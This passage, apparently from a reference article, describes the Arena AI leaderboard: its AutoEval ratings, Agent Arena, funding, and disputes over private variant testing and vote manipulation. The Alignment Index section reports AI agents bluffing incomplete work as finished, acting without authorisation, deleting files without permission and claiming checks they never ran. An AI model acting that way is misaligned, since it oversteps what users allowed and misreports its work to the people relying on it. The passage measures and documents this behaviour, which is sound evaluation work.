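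When a new model arrives, the software samples real prompts from recent battles, along with an answer that another model gave to each. The new model answers the same prompts, and the reward model scores both answers. The software converts the difference in scores into the probability that the new model would have won, so equal scores give a 50% chance. The usual rating method then combines these artificial votes with the human votes on other models. The new model has a rating within an hour, labelled "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

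Arena tested AutoEval on more than 40 models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained on votes up to the end of that month. AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the human one, and most of its predicted scores fell within the confidence intervals of the human scores. When the human scores of two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval ranked the higher-scoring one first over 90% of the time, and when they were more than 15 points apart, it always did. The text reward model also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did as judges.

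The results by size of gap are more informative than the correlation, since MT-Bench also had a high correlation. They show that AutoEval can place a new model in roughly the right part of the table but can't determine the order at the top, where dozens of models may lie within 50 points. When models are within five points of each other, human votes usually can't separate them either.

AutoEval is also trained to predict people's votes, so if voters overlook factual errors in confident answers, it will learn to overlook them too. It may lag behind when tastes change or when new models do something that past models couldn't. Arena lists shifting preferences among the main difficulties, along with ties, long conversations and coding, where a program's appearance matters as well as whether it works.

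In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on rewards derived partly from five million votes, which raised the model to second place on the live text-to-image ranking. A developer could train a text model the same way, and if its reward model resembled Arena's, AutoEval would no longer be an independent check on that text model.

### Do judges favour themselves?

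Later evidence supports Arena's decision to train a separate reward model rather than use a leading chatbot as the judge. In September 2026, Arena reported that models acting as judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick those answers. For example, if people preferred a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model itself would pick them in 68%.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives another possible reason why judges vote for their own answers. A judge often faces questions it got wrong itself, and if it can't tell which answer is right, it may vote for its own wrong answer by mistake. The study therefore compared how often a judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Self-preference seems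 to be real, but about half of the reported cases may have been ordinary mistakes.

AutoEval's reward model isn't ranked on the leaderboard, so it can't favour its own answers. It could still be biased towards related models if Arena built it from an existing language model.

Another approach is to give the judge more information than the text of an answer. In November 2026 Arena tested judges that open an application and use it as a person would. A model trained only on rewards from such judges gained 50 Arena points.

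### Agent Arena

Side-by-side votes work badly for agents, systems in which a model does a task by running commands, editing files and searching the web. A task may take dozens of steps, and few people would supervise two copies of it to compare them. Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, therefore gives each user one randomly chosen model and measures how the work goes.

In one week that Arena described, users set 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video. About three-quarters of the sessions used at least one tool. The first leaderboard combined five signals:

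| Signal | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after one of its commands failed |
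| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist |

As in a randomized medical trial, Arena assigns models to users at random, so each model receives a similar mix of easy and hard tasks and of patient and impatient users. A difference in average results should therefore come from the model. Arena calls this difference the treatment effect and measures it against the average across all models, weighted equally. If users approved 70% of one model's tasks and the average was 62%, the model's effect would be plus 8 points. Arena calculated the effect separately for each of five signals and averaged the results, giving recent sessions more weight.

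This kind of score is relative to the other models in the comparison. When stronger models are added, the average rises and an older model's score falls, even though the model hasn't changed.

Random assignment also makes the comparison between models fair only when all sessions are counted. If people leave without clicking anything when a model fails, its approval rate will overstate its performance. Two of the original signals had a similar flaw because they counted only sessions in which something had already gone wrong. A model that needed no corrections got no credit for steerability, and a model that never made a faulty command got no credit for recovery.

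Arena has since fixed both the steerability and bash recovery measures, according to its changelog. From 30 September 2026, steerability took every reply into account, so getting things right the first time counted. On 12 October, Arena replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, which measures failures per command. The old rules had also counted some searches that found nothing as errors and missed some real errors, so a model judge now decides whether a command failed. Many models changed position as a result.

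In August, Arena added separate rankings by type of task and figures for the cost of a task. Some models with low list prices can cost more per task than those prices suggest, because they take more steps or need more prompting. The software around a model, known as the harness, also affects cost. In a September test of 21 combinations of model and harness, Arena found large differences in cost even where success rates were similar. Agent Arena at first rated only the main model, though its method can also randomise the harness and other parts.

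On 18 November 2026 Arena revised the signals and definitions again and introduced the Agent Arena Index to make the scores clearer. The table therefore shows the five signals the ranking started with, and scores from June can't be compared directly with those from December.

### The Alignment Index

Users' approval is a poor guide to whether an agent behaved well, because users may not notice that part of the work is missing. When Arena launched Agent Arena, it reported that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as finished, which it called "bluffing". On 8 October 2026 it published a separate ranking of such failures, the Alignment Index, based on 90,000 real sessions with 27 models.

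The index tracks failures such as unauthorised action, where an agent does something the user didn't ask for; false attribution, where it credits a statement or fact to the wrong source; and deceptive completion, where it reports finishing a task it hasn't finished.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Newer generations of models generally did better. But Arena found that some leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had never made.

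## The company and the dispute over fair testing

### From research project to company

For its first two years, the site ran on donations of money, computing time and model access, which LMSYS (2024) said came with "no strings attached". Chiang and colleagues thanked supporters including Google, whose models the site ranked, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that later invested in the company.

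The team announced the company, Arena Intelligence Inc., on 17 April 2025. According to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, its leaders were Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both until recently researchers at Berkeley, and their adviser Ion Stoica, who had co-founded the software companies Databricks and Anyscale. LMArena said in the announcement that some of the team had graduated and wanted to keep working on the site, and that a company could pay for a bigger team and a better service. The founders promised that the leaderboard would never favour any developer. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025), they had no investors or settled business model yet but expected AI companies to pay for evaluations.

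On 21 May 2025, LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding, led by Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. The round valued the company at $600 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025).

The company began charging for evaluations in September 2025, when LMArena's *New Product* introduced AI Evaluations. The service gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on the site's votes, along with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. By January 2026, annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) was $30 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported that the company raised $150 million that month at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The company also shortened its name to Arena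 that month, since it now ranked more than language models.

Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). On 8 October Arena announced another $200 million in funding at a valuation of $3.1 billion. IT之家 reported that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round.

The site grew along with the business. The 2026 figures here come from the research firm Sacra, and the earlier ones from the operators.

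| Date | Votes | Users |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 240,000 in total | 90,000 in total |
| Spring 2024 | over 800,000 in total | – |
| September 2025 | over 2 million a month | over 3 million a month |
| January 2026 | – | 5 million visitors a month |
| June 2026 | 82 million in total | 10 million visitors a month |

Nine months at two million votes a month would add only 18 million, so either voting sped up sharply after September 2025 or the total of 82 million includes more kinds of vote.

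### Llama 4

In early April 2025, shortly before the founders announced the company, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, went straight to second place. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. The score may have been accurate for the version that voters saw, but people could learn little from it about the version they could download.

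LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customised to please voters. LMArena also promised to update its rules, which limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use but included no check that the tested and released versions were the same.

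Under Arena's 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. An earlier version of the rules from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions) for a public model on the site. The later version omits this permission.

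### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta's case was part of a wider problem. They studied about two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. They complained mainly that some developers could test many versions in private and publish only the best, that the same developers received far more data, and that the site retired models without telling anyone.

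The team collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to count private variants. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for models that read images. Reka, a small company, had one, and university labs had none. A developer saw the scores of all its variants, but the public saw only the scores of models it released.

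Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many as the system could handle. It had tested nine such models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, although Cohere entered some of them for the study.

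The 2024 LMSYS rules describe private testing but don't mention testing several variants at once. LMArena added that to the rules in mid-2025. A developer that read the earlier rules would have known it could test an unreleased model, but not that a rival could test 27.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a model's true rating is 1200, but luck in the voting makes each test come out at either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. A single test gives 1200 on average. If the developer tests two identical copies and publishes the better score, it gets 1210 unless both come out low, which happens one time in four, so the published score averages 1205. With five copies the average rises to about 1209, although the model is the same.

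In practice the error can be any size, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. The next table gives the average inflation in rating points, assuming that all the variants are equally good, their opponents are about as strong, and 36% of votes have no winner, the share on the site up to August 2024.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 14 | 8 |
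| 27 | 18 | 10 |
| 50 | 20 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect from a simulation of variants with an average rating of 1200. They gave the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how different Singh and colleagues had assumed the variants to be. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed two effects, picking a lucky variant and picking one that is actually better, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. When LMArena simulated identical models, the inflation was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which matches the table.

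LMArena is right that luck alone can't produce 100 points. It also pointed out that new votes correct the error. If 3,000 test votes overstate a rating by 10 points and the next 3,000 are accurate, the combined rating is about 5 points too high. But at the time, the site published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing, so the inflation was largest when the model first appeared on the leaderboard. Even 10 points can change the order of closely matched models.

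Picking a variant that is really better raises a separate fairness problem. A developer with 27 different variants can learn which one voters like most, while a rival with one entry has to guess. The chosen variant's score isn't false, since voters do prefer it, but the selection rewards whatever pleases voters on this site, as with Maverick's conversational version. According to The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

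Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a developer that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from such noise. The experiment shows that this effect exists, but one pair isn't enough to show how large it usually is. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and at least part of that gap probably came from a real difference in how much voters liked them.

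### Who gets the data

Each battle also gives developers information, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Private variants increase a developer's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The site also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable, and that large labs tend to have several of them.

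The two sides gave similar figures for open models, those that anyone can download, although they seemed to disagree. LMArena objected to a claim that these models had only 8.8% of the data and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues listed models with downloadable weights but more restrictive licences separately, at 29.7%, for a combined share of 38.6%.

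"The Leaderboard Illusion" tests whether training on Arena data helps by comparing three copies of a small Cohere model, each trained on a different mixture of data, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered questions from Arena-Hard, the automatic test built from the site's prompts, and a GPT-4o model judged the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
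|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the knowledge score fell slightly. LMArena fairly objected that a result on Arena-Hard, which has no human voters, doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. The experiment also doesn't show whether Arena's conversations helped more than other real chats would have, and developers can train on the conversations that LMArena publishes. Some advantage from private access is still plausible, because 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

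### Retired models

The site's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. These included 80% of closed models, 88% of those with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source ones. The difference between the groups is modest because the site retires most models eventually.

Retirement can also distort the ratings of the models that remain, as a simulation with four models showed. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another, and halfway through, the prompts shifted towards the second kind. If D had already been retired, B's rating reflected its early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed. B and C then ranked too high, and A and D too low. Something similar could happen on the real site, where the share of prompts in languages other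 than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. LMArena did not dispute the count of retired models and promised to mark them clearly.

### Which rules changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those of private variants | Private scores still go only to the developer |
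| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer | No fixed limit, but at least 20% of battles are between public models |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No such requirement |
| Give more battles to models with uncertain ratings | Mostly equal rates, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list since June 2025 |

Arena also made its own change to deal with lucky scores. It now marks a score as preliminary if the developer tested the model privately, and keeps the label until enough people have voted after the release. LMArena first planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models at once.

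In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. By April 2026 the company promised only "a fraction of the data".

### Dishonest and careless voters

Users, as well as developers, could distort the ranking. Chiang and colleagues tested a way to detect users whose votes look abnormal. The method compares each vote with earlier users' votes on the same two models and calculates how unusual it is. It then combines these results across a user's votes and flags the user if the whole pattern is too unlikely.

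The team tested the method on 50 users. They had picked out 25 by hand as anomalous because they typed gibberish or repeated the same prompt, such as "hi", a hundred times. The other 25 were ordinary users with at least 50 votes each.

| Setting | Users flagged | Anomalous users among them | Anomalous users missed | Normal users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 14 | 13 | 12 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
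| Looser | 29 | 21 | 4 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

At the stricter setting, about 90% of the users the method flagged were anomalous. The paper reports this as the true positive rate, but the method caught only 52% of the anomalous users at that setting and 84% at the looser one.

The stricter setting would also raise many more false alarms on the real site, where anomalous users are presumably a small minority. If 100 of 10,000 users were anomalous, it would catch 52 of them and wrongly flag about 400 normal users. The test users were also careless rather than deliberately deceptive. The method mostly missed people who behaved normally some of the time, as a voter trying to promote a particular model probably would.

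A few votes can change which model ranks first when the leaders are nearly tied. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) studied 57,477 public Arena votes on 64 models. Reversing just three votes, or removing five, put a different model in first place. In a basketball dataset, reversing 15 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team. The researchers chose the most influential votes using the complete data, so these numbers mostly show how close the leaders were. Thirty random changes barely affected the ranking. Moving a model past its neighbour by a statistically clear margin took about 13 times as many votes on average.

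The same paper cites a 2025 study by Min and colleagues as evidence that added votes can also shift a ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to estimate how many votes that takes. Manipulating under 2% of the votes could lift some models by two or three places, and about 10% could lift a model by as many as 20.

In that dataset, 2% is about 2,000 votes. In September 2025, 2% of the month's votes on the site would have been 40,000, which would be harder to produce unnoticed. New models and small category rankings have far fewer votes, so they are easier targets.

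### Selling tests to the companies it ranks

When Arena announced its October 2026 funding, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and that it was taking on this role. But its main customers include AI developers, who care about their places on its leaderboard. According to Sacra, customers pay based on how much testing they do. A limit of three private variants per developer would therefore probably cost Arena money. Singh and colleagues proposed that limit before the paid service existed.

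When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method whether or not their developers were customers, to keep the public leaderboard free, and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open models. Some of the rules support these promises. For example, once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test to avoid a bad score. The company also has a commercial reason to be fair, because developers would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted.

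That reason holds only to the extent that outsiders can notice unfair treatment. They can't see the unpublished votes or how many private variants a customer tried before choosing one to release. Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of battles from the site to estimate that number for a three-month period. They complained that the company's rules gave large developers an advantage, but did not accuse it of altering anyone's score. The rule that mattered most to them, keeping the scores of unreleased variants private, is still in force. Arena could keep those scores private and still state beside each ranked model how many variants its developer had tested.
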